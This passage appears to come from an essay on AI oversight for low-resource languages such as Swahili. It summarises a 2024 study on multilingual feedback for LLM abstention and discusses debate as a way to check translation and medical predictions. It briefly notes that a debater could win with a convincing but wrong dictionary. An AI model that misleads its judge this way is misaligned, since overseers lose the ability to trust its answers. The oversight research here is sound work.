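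*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used feedback in several languages to help a model decide when not to answer. The model proposed an answer, wrote feedback on it in three languages related to the question's language, and then judged whether the answer was true. It abstained if it judged the answer false. The test covered seven South Asian languages that the study classes as low-resource by their share of training data. A decision counted as correct if the model kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one.

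On exam questions, GPT-4 decided correctly 67.8% of the time with feedback in related languages, compared with 63.1% with randomly chosen languages, 61.7% with English, and 61.3% with the language of the question. Decisions were best when the pieces of feedback contradicted each other, which happened most often with related languages.

Even the best version made the wrong decision on about a third of the questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The method might also suit Swahili less well, because most related languages, such as Shona and Kinyarwanda, have even less text. For oversight, a more practical version might run the same debate in English and Swahili and send the case to a pharmacist if the verdicts differ.

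### Translation without a bilingual checker

Each of these checks relies at some point on bilingual people or on systems trained with translated text. Without either, translation becomes a hard problem for alignment. A model trained on large amounts of text in English and in another language, with no translations between them, may become fluent in both and so have much of what it needs to translate. If nobody speaks both languages, it is much less clear how to train the model to translate as well as it can. A person who reads only English can't tell which of two English explanations of a foreign sentence is better, so ordinary human feedback doesn't work.

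Debate doesn't obviously help a judge settle what a word means. Suppose one debater says that a word means "fever" and the other says "mild fever". In a debate about how many primes are in a range, the debaters could narrow their dispute to whether a single number is prime. But the evidence for a word's meaning is spread thinly over thousands of sentences, and the debaters may also disagree about the other words in each sentence. The judge could instead ask each debater for a whole dictionary and see which one makes more sense of a randomly chosen passage, though a debater might still win with a convincing but wrong dictionary.

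Swahili is far from this extreme, because many of its speakers also speak English and can check a translation. But the same difficulty can arise within one language. A model trained on many thousands of case notes might correctly predict that a dose will harm a particular child, even though no single fact explains why. A debater could then have the right answer but no line in the leaflet to show the nurse.
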